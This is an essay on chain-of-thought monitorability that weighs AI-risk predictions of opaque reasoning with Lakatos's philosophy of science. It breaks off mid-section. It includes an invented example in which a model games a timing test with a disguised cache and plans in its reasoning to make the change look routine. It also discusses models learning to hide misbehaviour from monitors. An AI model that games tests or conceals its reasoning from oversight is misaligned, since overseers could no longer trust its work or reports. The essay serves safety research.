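# Readable chain-of-thought reasoning as a surprise for AI risk theories of opaque cognition

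## Models that reason in readable text

A chain of thought is the text that an AI model writes to itself while it works towards an answer or an action. The strongest AI systems have worked this way since 2024, and people can usually follow the text. The model restates the problem, tries something, notices a mistake and tries again. Many writers on the dangers of advanced AI had expected powerful systems to think in a form that no human could read. Safety researchers began to use chains of thought to catch models misbehaving, but in 2025 some of them warned that this method might stop working. If developers trained models to keep thoughts of misbehaving out of the text, the models might learn to hide those thoughts and still misbehave.

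### What happens between one word and the next

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all the leading ones use a design called the transformer, which Raschka describes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each of which transforms them and mixes in information from earlier in the text. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, has 22 such blocks. After the last block, the network produces one new token. The software adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

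People can read the tokens that go into a model and the tokens that come out. Researchers can translate some of the vectors in between into words, but they do not know what most of these patterns of numbers represent.

A forward pass, which is one run through the network, involves a huge amount of arithmetic, nearly all of it done in parallel. It has much less room for work in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Adding eight numbers in parallel takes three rounds, because you can add four pairs, then two pairs, then one. Repeatedly squaring a number, keeping only a remainder each time, gains little from parallel work because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Serial depth is the number of consecutive steps that a computation has room for.

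Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the idea exact. They treat the network as a circuit of elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. *Opaque* serial depth counts only the stretch between one point that a person can read and the next. In an ordinary transformer every token is a readable point, so the count covers a single forward pass, and it grows no faster than some multiple of

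L × (log T + log D)

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text and D the length of the vectors. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models they calculated a ceiling of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations, or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the text adds only 20. These are single arithmetic operations, so a step of reasoning in the everyday sense presumably uses up a good many of them.

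Writing lets a transformer get around the ceiling. Within a pass, information travels only up through the layers, but each token the model writes becomes input that the next pass can build on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as working memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can, on its own, solve only a narrow class of problems, those solvable by circuits whose depth stays the same as the problem grows. If it writes T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided its vectors lengthen slightly with the size of the problem. In practice, the written steps helped dramatically on tasks such as repeated squaring, especially in models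 with few layers. For ordinary arithmetic, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which a model's score on grade-school word problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps.

The 2021 figure is out of date, and models can now do much more in a single pass. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test had solved problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributed gains in unwritten reasoning to better base models and some architectural changes.

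Architecture could matter far more than it has so far. If a model fed its vectors straight back into itself instead of turning them into tokens, and nobody could read those vectors, a thousand such steps would multiply the ceiling on opaque depth by a thousand under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula. Astra reportedly does something much milder, called recurrent depth or looping, which sends the vectors through some of the same blocks more than once before producing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, described the worry that other companies would copy the method and take it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about keeping the reasoning open to monitoring. In a remark that Raschka quotes, he put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of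 GPT-4's.

### Rewarding the answer and leaving the reasoning alone

Before 2024, people mostly got a chain of thought by using a prompt such as "think step by step". A reasoning model doesn't need such a prompt, because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the first version of the model, R1-Zero, is one of the purest examples of this training.

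DeepSeek's researchers started from a language model that had already learned from a vast amount of text. They gave it questions whose answers a program could check, and for each question they had it write 16 attempts, each with reasoning followed by an answer. The program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran computer code against a set of tests. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to the score

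A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where r is the attempt's own reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The score applies to the whole attempt, so the reasoning that came before a right answer becomes more likely along with it. Nobody has to judge whether the reasoning was any good.

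This method, outcome-based reinforcement learning, raised R1-Zero's accuracy on a well-known American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work, often after the word "wait". DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers, and gave this the same weight as a correct answer, but it set no requirements for what the reasoning contained.

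Developers train final answers to be helpful and harmless, so an answer that announced a plan to cheat would score badly. They normally don't penalize the same plan in the chain of thought, and this difference is what matters for safety. Korbak and colleagues compare the reasoning to the network's internal numbers, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer, so both may contain intentions that answers are trained not to show. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. But when someone asks a chatbot to think step by step, the text it writes has to meet the same standards as the rest of the output.

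Developers sometimes grade the reasoning as well as the answer during training. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, so DeepSeek trained the finished R1 with an added reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. R1's safety grader also evaluated the reasoning together with the answer. OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has reported doing so by accident.

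### A cheat that shows only in the reasoning

Suppose a delivery company has a program that takes nine seconds to plan a route for its vans. An engineer asks a reasoning model to get this under one second and supplies an automatic test. The test has the program plan a route once to warm up, then plan the same route again, and times only the second run.

The model looks for a faster method in its chain of thought and does not find one. Then it writes that the timed run repeats the warm-up route. The test would pass if the program saved the first plan and returned it, although real routes differ every day and would still take nine seconds. The model chooses this approach and adds that a comment about caching will make the change look routine. The final code has four new lines that save each finished plan and reuse it when the same request is repeated. The comment above them is "cache results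 to avoid repeated work".

The test passes, and in training the attempt would earn full reward. An engineer who read only the code would probably approve it. Caches are common, and an honest programmer who believed that customers often repeat requests might have written the same four lines. But the lines are reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task, and the evidence for this is in the chain of thought.

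A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads what a model writes or does and flags misbehavior. A monitor would have little trouble judging the route planner if it could read the chain of thought, but would have to guess from the code alone. Real cases can be just as explicit. Korbak and colleagues quote models that wrote "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one advanced model now typically reviews both the actions and the reasoning of another. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can tell from what it sees whether a model is misbehaving. OpenAI measured it in 2025 with 13 evaluations, and in almost every setting a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs.

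### What was surprising, and how much of it looking can establish

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak, a joint lead author of the 2025 paper, recalls what researchers expected early in deep learning, about ten years before. They believed that capable agents would be black-box networks trained to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces. Humans would be able to judge such agents only by their behavior, without seeing their goals, beliefs or plans. "But we were lucky," he says. The agents that arrived had learned from human language and reasoned in it before they acted, which he stresses had been far from clear in advance.

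This is a recollection from someone who was making the case for monitoring, and he uses "we" loosely. The evidence for what particular writers expected, and how firmly, is in the texts they published before the event. But the contrast he describes is clear enough.

It is lucky that models reason in readable text, but it is easy to infer too much from this. The weakest claim is that the text is readable. A stronger claim is that it reflects the computation that drives the model's behavior. The strongest is that it shows everything relevant that went on in the model. Only the first is obvious from looking at the text, and even it has exceptions, such as R1-Zero's mixture of languages and the odd private uses of words that Korbak mentions.

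Researchers need experiments to find out whether the text reflects the computation. They can alter a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In the invented case, they could delete the sentence about the repeated route and see whether the model still adds the cache. They can also slip a hint into a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint made the difference. In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI used hidden changes of this kind, among other methods, and found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. However, monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Serial depth gives some evidence that the text reflects the computation on hard tasks, because work too long for one pass has to go through the text somewhere, but it doesn't establish which part of the work does. Korbak and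 colleagues allow that a model could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its internal numbers.

The evidence is against models being wholly transparent. A model that can solve a 40-minute contest problem without writing anything down is doing a lot of reasoning that readers of its text won't see. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a readable token is only a snapshot of part of the computation, but they note that chains of thought often lay out the reasoning explicitly because language models learn from how people write. Monitoring doesn't require full transparency, as long as the plans that matter appear in the text.

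Earlier theorists who expected opaque minds were wrong about the form reasoning models' thinking would take, but these distinctions let them answer that the important thinking happens in the model's internal computations, or soon will. That reply might be a fair clarification, or it might make their theory impossible to disprove.

It is similarly unclear whether the 2025 warning was a prediction that followed from the field's older reasoning or a repair after the fact. Suppose the developer of the route-planning model adds a monitor to training and takes away reward whenever the chain of thought mentions fooling a test. The model can regain the reward by giving up the cheat, or by adding the same four lines without writing down why. The warning was that enough pressure of this kind would produce the second result. People who knew Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking its target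 once someone optimizes it, could have foreseen this before any reasoning model existed. A sceptic will reply that the theories had led people to expect unreadable thought, and that the warning about thought becoming unreadable under pressure came only after readable thought had arrived. Philosophers of science, including Imre Lakatos, have worked out ways to tell a theory that predicts from one that is only patched afterwards.

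## How to tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards

Scientists often keep a theory after one of its predictions has failed, and sometimes they are right to. If the earth goes round the sun, as Copernicus argued in 1543, then the nearer stars should seem to shift against the farther ones as the earth moves. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, because it is tiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that astronomers had by then long treated the sun-centred system as established fact.

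The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should say in advance what would refute a theory, and drop the theory if that happens. Imre Lakatos thought scientists who followed this rule would have abandoned much of the best science, but he didn't want to excuse people who explain away every failure. In a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he tried to distinguish reasonable repairs to a theory from excuses.

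### Research programmes and their repairs

Lakatos judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes, instead of single theories. A programme's hard core is the set of claims that the people working on it have decided not to give up. For Newton's followers, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. An astronomer can't use these laws alone to predict what will appear in the night sky, and also needs assumptions such as the masses and positions of the planets and the way telescopes work. Lakatos called these assumptions the protective belt, because when a prediction fails, scientists change something in the belt and leave the core alone.

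You can protect almost any idea in this way, so Lakatos looked at what the changes achieve. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that nobody had reason to expect before, and some of those predictions turn out to be right. He allowed for long runs of failure between successes. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos gave Marxism as an example of a degenerating programme. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society, and when it happened in Russia, which was less industrialized, they explained the failed prediction afterwards.

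Lakatos also thought that a good programme has a positive heuristic, standing guidance on which problems to tackle and how to develop the protective belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, and later let the balls spin and the planets pull on each other. According to Lakatos, no awkward observation prompted the early changes. Newton knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them.

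People usually call a repair "ad hoc" when they suspect that it exists only to save the theory. Lakatos separated three complaints covered by this phrase, and the planets illustrate two of them. In the 1840s, Uranus was departing from its calculated path. Following Newton's programme, astronomers looked for another body whose gravity was pulling it and found Neptune. Mercury also departed from its calculated path, so they tried the same idea and proposed Vulcan, a planet even closer to the sun, but nobody ever found it.

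A Newtonian could have declared that the law of gravitation holds for every planet except Mercury. This change is ad hoc in the plainest sense, because it predicts nothing new. The Vulcan hypothesis made new predictions that anyone could check by looking for the planet, but it was ad hoc in a second sense because those predictions failed. Lakatos also called a successful change ad hoc if it patches the theory without following from the positive heuristic. An example is the formula Max Planck found in 1900 for the radiation of hot bodies, which fitted the measurements before he had a physical reason for it.

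It can take a very long time to find out which kind of repair a theory has received. William Prout proposed in 1815 that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so his supporters expected the weight of each element to be a whole number of hydrogen weights. When chlorine came out at 35.5, they blamed the chemists' purification methods. That sounds like a poor excuse, and some chemists gave up on the idea. A century later, physicists in Ernest Rutherford's school realized that chemically pure chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different weights, which the chemists' methods could not separate. Lakatos concluded that critics should treat young research programmes leniently.

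### When a known fact can count as a prediction

In 1970 Lakatos mostly took a "novel" fact to be one that nobody knew yet. The standard objection to this older view is the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which was known decades before general relativity explained it but is still widely counted as evidence for the theory.

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun creeps forward from one orbit to the next. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of the movement, but about 43 arcseconds per century are left over, and an arcsecond is only 1/3600 of a degree. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years when Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. On his theory, the extra movement in each orbit, measured in radians, is

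6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, a half the orbit's longest diameter and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. The planet completes some 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43.

Physicists counted this as strong support for the theory, and they seem to have been right. But if only previously unknown facts count, it gave the theory no support. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a known fact can count as novel if the theorist did not devise the theory to explain it, and Lakatos accepted the amendment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that Zahar had failed to separate two ideas. A fact might be novel because the theorist was not trying to explain it, or because the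 theorist did not use it to build the theory. Later writers who took this approach mostly chose the second definition.

It can also be hard to establish whether a theorist used a fact to build a theory. Einstein had hoped for years to explain Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and Michele Besso tested an early version of general relativity against it and got the wrong figure, 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept working on that version for two more years, but when he abandoned it, he listed the Mercury result among his reasons. It is therefore unclear whether he used Mercury to build the final theory. Some philosophers dislike this approach because it seems to make the evidence for a theory depend on what the theorist was thinking.

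John Worrall puts it better by asking whether the theorist needed the fact to build the theory. Every quantity in Einstein's formula was determined independently of the puzzle about Mercury, so he had nothing to adjust to make the answer 43. Supporters of Vulcan, however, could choose its mass and orbit to match Mercury's motion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on prediction gives an example from Worrall that is closer to the AI case. The theory that light is a wave does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. You can work it out by shining the light through two slits and measuring the pattern of bright and dark bands. The pattern then fits the theory only because you used it to set the wavelength, so by itself it gives you no reason to believe that light is a wave. But once the wavelength is set, the theory also predicts what will happen with a single slit.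 If that prediction succeeds, it supports both the completed theory and the wave idea behind it. A theorist can therefore adjust a theory to fit a surprising fact, which does not support the theory, and still gain support from later predictions that succeed.

### Tests that a false claim would fail

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks people value novelty because they want severe tests. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she defines a severe test as one that a claim would very probably have failed if it were false. Novel predictions often provide such tests, but novelty and severity don't always go together.

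Suppose a teacher calculates the average of a class's exam scores and announces that it is 1,120. She based her claim entirely on the scores, yet they support it about as strongly as data can support any claim, because a wrong average would not have matched them. Someone who predicts that AI companies will release new models next year is making a real prediction, but it has almost no chance of being wrong.

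Mayo also discusses a study of how children's early experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, relate to later traits such as nail-biting. The investigators looked at so many experiences that some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. A researcher who picks these out afterwards and presents them as findings has not tested anything severely. Writers on AI risk have published many essays, forecasts and forum posts that often contradict one another, so anyone who searches them today for a passage that fits what happened will probably find one. The passage's early date will not mean much unless the passage represents what its author, or the field, was generally saying.

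In a 2019 talk, *Severe Testing*, Mayo gave a minimum requirement: a claim has not passed a severe test if people have done little that could have refuted it. This is a problem for theories about machines that nobody has built yet, since there may be little anyone can do that could refute them.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more specific reason to be wary of accommodation, which means adjusting a theory so that it fits a result already known. Real measurements contain errors. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, but then it fits the errors as well as the pattern, and it will predict the next point badly. This is overfitting. The two philosophers draw on a statistical result that estimates a model's future accuracy as

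log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of quantities the modeller was free to adjust. If a model with two such quantities scores −20 on the first term and a model with six scores −17, the simpler model ends up ahead, at −22 against −23, although it fits the known data less well.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny proposes her theory after seeing part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. Who predicted what makes no difference if you can inspect both theories and calculate their scores, but if you can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Calculating a score requires counting a theory's adjustable quantities, and nobody knows how to do that for an essay about the future of AI. Readers of such essays can therefore almost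 never calculate the score, so the record of who predicted what is more useful to them than it would be to a physicist.

### Why the date should matter at all

John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on probability as well as economics, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On his view, how well a fact supports a theory depends only on the theory and the fact, because whether the fact follows from the theory doesn't depend on when someone wrote the theory.

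The philosopher Colin Howson agreed and offered a simple case. You draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 300 of them are black. You conclude that about 30% of the urn's tickets are black. You built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well. Howson had another explanation for why theories adjusted to fit known data so often look weak. Filling a gap in a theory in one particular way makes the theory more specific, so it has more ways to be wrong and is less probable from the start.

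In *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Votsis quotes Worrall's objection to judging a theory only by whether it has the right consequences. Anyone can build any core idea into a system that has the right consequences, so if nothing else counted, evidence could never favour one core idea over another. For example, an astronomer who put the earth at the centre could match the planets' movements by adding enough extra circles. Howson can answer that every extra circle makes the system less probable. Both sides think the system with the extra circles is worse, and they mostly disagree about how to describe the fault.

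Keynes's objection leaves out that a forecast's early date is evidence about the forecaster's method, and through it about the rest of the forecast. Patrick Maher shows this with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds a guess that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down the same list of 100 before anyone has tossed the coin, and the first 99 entries all prove correct. You would trust the second person's prediction of the last toss but not the first person's, although their lists are identical. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has some reliable method. People who ask whether to believe AI risk researchers are largely asking about the researchers' method, because the warnings they most want to assess concern systems that don't exist yet.

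Predicting a result can also make the evidence for it less trustworthy. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that scientists are less likely to have manipulated or invented data if the theory came after the data. This matters even where nobody suspects fraud, because safety researchers who expect models to hide their reasoning also choose the models, tasks and penalties in the experiments that look for it.

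### AI risk as a research programme

In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Hubert Dreyfus applied Lakatos's term "degenerating research programme" to the older attempt to build intelligence out of symbols and explicit rules. He was judging whether that approach could produce intelligence, which has little bearing on whether intelligent machines would be dangerous.

People who work on AI risk have never agreed on which claims to hold fixed. A plausible hard core would include the claims that a system can be very capable without having good aims, and that many different aims would give it reason to gain resources and resist shutdown. It would probably also include the claim that training rewards what developers can measure, which is never quite what they want. But some researchers argue from what an ideally rational agent would do and others from what training does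 to neural networks, and they disagree about how much follows from each claim. Someone who worries mainly about people misusing AI could reject all three.

The positive heuristic is perhaps easier to identify. When someone proposes a way to train or check an AI, the heuristic is to ask how a system could score well on it without doing what it is for, and to expect harder training to find that way. Applying this to a monitor that reads chains of thought gets you close to the 2025 warning. However, the guidance is much vaguer than Newton's. It helps predict what will go wrong under enough optimization pressure (the push that training rewards exert on a model), but not how much is enough. When nothing goes wrong, its defenders can always say that the pressure was too weak. The heuristic also isn't unique to people who worry about AI risk. Goodhart's law began in economics, and many engineers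 with no interest in catastrophe have watched a model exploit a badly chosen reward.

If the expectation of unreadable thinking was an assumption about how engineers would happen to build AI, it was part of the protective belt, and theorists could replace it as easily as astronomers added Neptune. If the rest of the argument depended on it, readable reasoning counted much more heavily against the theory. It would be easy to put the expectation in the belt today simply because it failed. Lakatos showed a similar temptation in his history of Prout. He wrote in his main text that Prout knew about the awkward atomic weights and blamed impure samples, but admitted in a footnote that Prout actually denied there were any and put chlorine at exactly 36. Lakatos advised historians to write the tidy version first and then check it against what people had said, which for AI risk means going back to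 the texts of 2021 and 2022.

Even a careful verdict on an active research field may not last. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that attempts to explain differences in IQ between groups by their environments had become a degenerating programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Lakatos, James Flynn's findings reversed that verdict thirteen years later. Flynn showed that children and grandchildren scored far higher than their parents and grandparents had, a rise that heredity could not explain.

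There are also two separate results to consider in the AI case. The first is that models turned out to reason in readable text. The 2025 warning takes this as its starting point, so it can claim no support from it, just as the wave theory could claim none from the bands that supplied the wavelength. The second is what happens when developers train against the reasoning they monitor. On this, the warning could be a heuristic prediction, one that follows from a programme's positive heuristic and that nobody built from the result it predicts. It could also be an accommodation, if its authors had already watched models hide their reasoning and then worked out why. Four questions help to tell which it is, and they apply equally to other claims about readable reasoning:

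1. Did anyone state the claim before the result? The date has to come before the particular result that the claim is about. A warning that came after readable reasoning could still have come before the first test of penalties on it.

2. Did its authors use the result to build it? Publication dates can mislead here, because researchers often hear about a result months before it appears.

3. Does the claim follow from the heuristic plus assumptions that its authors stated? If it also needs an assumption that nobody would have thought of without knowing the result, it is a patch.

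4. Could the claim have failed, and would a rival view have said otherwise? Someone with more faith in training might have expected penalties for bad thoughts to produce better behavior. An experiment supports the warning over that view only if the two lead you to expect different results.

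## What AI risk writers expected in 2021 and 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been warning about advanced AI for about two decades when he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022. The list gives dozens of reasons why he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, would probably kill everyone. Items 25, 32 and 33 concern what goes on inside a model and how much of it people could understand. Of the texts from this period, this one should be the most likely to commit its author to the view that AI would be unreadable.

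### Three items from "AGI Ruin"

Item 25 is about the network's internal numbers. Yudkowsky wrote that people had "no idea" what was going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that a graph of where a layer directs its attention doesn't show whether the model was planning to kill you. He was describing what people knew in 2022, not making a forecast. Reasoning models don't contradict his claim, because most of their vectors are still unreadable. But they weaken the conclusion many readers would have drawn from it, because people can now often read what a model wrote and learn whether it was planning to cheat, without understanding any of the matrices.

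Item 32 is closer to the subject because it is about words. Yudkowsky argued that speech and writing expose only the surface of human thought, and that nobody can put the rest into a dataset. He concluded that it is "hard and probably impossible" to train a powerful system entirely by imitation of human words or other material people can read. He made an exception for a system powerful enough to contain an inner intelligence that figures out what humans would say, but he thought this would no longer really be imitation of human thought.

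A powerful system that had learned by imitation alone would be evidence against item 32, but reasoning models don't fit that description. If anything, R1-Zero supports Yudkowsky's view, since it was rather weak at mathematics until DeepSeek added reinforcement learning to what it had learned by predicting text. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models purely to imitate text that R1 had written, and they became good at mathematics too. Item 32 as worded seems to cover these models, because people can read the text they imitated. However, R1 needed reinforcement learning before it could write that text, so imitation only passed on an existing skill.

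Yudkowsky's reason for item 32 has held up less well than his conclusion. Models have got very far by writing words to themselves and reading them back, which you wouldn't expect if words were only a trace of real thinking. They also do a lot of computation between words, so the words aren't all of their reasoning, but words have proved a much better medium for hard reasoning than you would expect from item 32.

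The exception also makes the item hard to test. If a pure imitator had become powerful, Yudkowsky could have replied that it must contain an inner intelligence, and nobody could have looked inside to check.

In item 33 he wrote that an AI doesn't have thoughts built from the concepts people use. His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He thought its contents were "very likely, incredibly alien" and would not translate well into comprehensible human thinking even if people could see them. This view rules out translating the vectors successfully into ordinary ideas, but doesn't strictly rule out a model that writes ordinary ideas down.

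Of the three items, this one fits worst with what happened. In OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, the readable text was usually a useful guide to what the model did, which is hard to explain if nothing inside the model corresponded to the thoughts it wrote. Yudkowsky could say that the text is a human-looking layer over something alien, but then it should be a poor guide to what the model does.

A reader who believed all three items would have been surprised by a model like R1. None of the items mentions models that write out their working, although researchers had been publishing on such models for months. But none is a forecast that AI would do its step-by-step reasoning in vectors, so it would be unfair to say that Yudkowsky predicted unreadable reasoning and got it wrong.

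### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, replied on June 19, 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called Yudkowsky's view of imitation "fairly plausible" but "not at all obvious". He thought five years of progress in language models had moved the odds to something like 50-50 that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the world. He also pointed out that developers had many options between copying people's individual reasoning steps and training only on outcomes.

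Christiano called Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" that AI minds would be alien. He thought AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting humans, even if language captures very little of human thought, because a model that predicts text gets feedback on every word. He also thought it quite possible that AI systems would build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and inquiry that human scientists would recognize.

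This is the closest Christiano came to discussing readable thought, but he wasn't predicting reasoning models. His 50-50 estimate was about imitation, whereas DeepSeek's method starts with a model trained to imitate and then rewards outcomes. He wrote that these points were not part of his central hopes for making AI safe. In a footnote, he listed the danger that training would find "opaque models of the world" that worked better than an automated version of human science.

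Christiano also said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky should lose credit over the progress of language models, and wished Yudkowsky would make some predictions. That complaint seems fair given how item 32 is worded. Several researchers agreed with Christiano in the comments. One had written a private list of disagreements when "AGI Ruin" came out, which included the argument against imitating human thought.

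### The Visible Thoughts Project

About six months before he published his list, Yudkowsky helped set up a project to make language models think readably. MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project on November 29 and offered $1.2 million for it. Nate Soares hypothesized in the announcement that training a language model to produce visible thoughts could make it easier to understand, and perhaps more capable.

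MIRI wanted to test this on text adventure games, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Language models could already play the dungeon master with modest success. MIRI asked writers to produce complete games that included the dungeon master's thoughts at each step. In the sample game, students at a magical academy hear a shout at breakfast. The thoughts record that zombies are attacking, that the shout came from a fire mage named Morven, and that the player's roommate will recognize the voice but doesn't know about the zombies. The roommate then says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire.

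Soares insisted that the thoughts help produce the story rather than explain it afterwards. If the training worked, an observer could read the thoughts and predict what would happen next, and changing a thought would change the story. Researchers later checked chains of thought in much the same way. Soares also said that the project did not constrain how the network came up with the thoughts internally.

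The data would have been expensive. MIRI expected a single game, with about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, to take a skilled author two months. It guessed it would need about 100 games, or 30 million words and 20 years of an author's time. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games and $1 million for the next hundred.

In 2021, the people most associated with expecting alien minds thought readable reasoning was plausible enough to fund. They didn't anticipate how easily models would learn it; R1-Zero later learned to write long chains of thought without any annotated examples. MIRI shut down its Visible Thoughts Project in May 2024, a few months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

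Soares wrote that he personally didn't have much hope in plans that depend on AI having thoughts people can interpret. But he also wrote that many proposals for making AI safe did depend on this in one form or another, and he cited examples in the work of the safety researchers Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Chris Olah and Jan Leike. He was using "thoughts" broadly, since Olah's research tries to read the network's internals rather than its text. These proposals also don't show that the researchers expected readable thoughts by default, since people can base a plan on something they know they will have to work for.

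### Lanham's proposal to make models think out loud

Tamera Lanham's "Externalized reasoning oversight," published on August 3, 2022, proposed forcing language models to write out their reasoning and checking it for deception and attempts to gain power. Researchers had already shown that models did better on logic and mathematics problems when they wrote out their steps. Lanham argued that checking the reasoning would give better protection than checking answers alone, because overseers would see what had led to each answer.

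She thought the method would work only if the reasoning was "authentic", a word she admitted she hadn't fully defined. She meant it to cover whatever people need in order to trust that bad reasoning can't go unseen. Her main idea for testing authenticity was to have researchers edit the chain of thought to find out which steps the answer depends on. She kept her draft tests on a separate page and altered the link to it so that no future model would learn about them from its training data.

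Lanham also suggested ways to make a model's reasoning more authentic. Developers could give the model fewer layers, so that it could do less reasoning in a single pass and would rely more on the text. Or they could train it alongside a second network trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal state halfway through. If the second network consistently failed, the model probably hadn't settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. She called these ideas far from complete and said they were only meant to show that the task might not be impossible.

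All of this was a research plan, not a forecast. Lanham acknowledged that there might be no way to test for authenticity or to build models that had it, and she was wary of training a model to reason acceptably, because it might learn to obscure its reasoning. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, her July 2023 post about two papers from the AI company Anthropic, reports the first results, in which models sometimes ignored the reasoning they had written, depending on the task and the size of the model.

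In the comments under her 2022 post, one reader described a "legibility penalty", meaning that a model that has to explain itself will fall behind one that doesn't, because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. Another agreed, and wrote that AI was moving towards training whole systems end to end, with intermediate steps that humans can't interpret. This commenter thought that readable components such as chains of thought could help for a while, but that a bigger end-to-end model would win in the long run.

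The commenter clearly expected AI reasoning to be opaque, and for the next few years that was wrong. But the same commenter thought mathematics and programming might be exceptions, because they are unusually easy to put into words, and that success in them might be enough for AI to transform the economy. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero on those subjects.

A different objection was that reading an AI's thoughts might not help even if they were completely honest. People have driven many species to extinction as a side effect of changing the environment. An AI with some enormous project might do the same to people without ever thinking about harming them. A monitor would find nothing suspicious in the text unless it could work out the plan's consequences itself.

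Lanham thought the approach promising, and a researcher at Ought, a group that built AI reasoning tools, replied that Ought was betting on a similar one. Ought split reasoning into small steps that didn't share the wider context, and it avoided training the whole process on its results.

### Roger's forecast and its condition

Fabien Roger came much closer to a prediction in a November 2022 post titled "By default, GPTs think in plain sight". He argued that when language models like OpenAI's GPTs reached human level, people would be able to follow how they did complicated tasks by reading their chains of thought.

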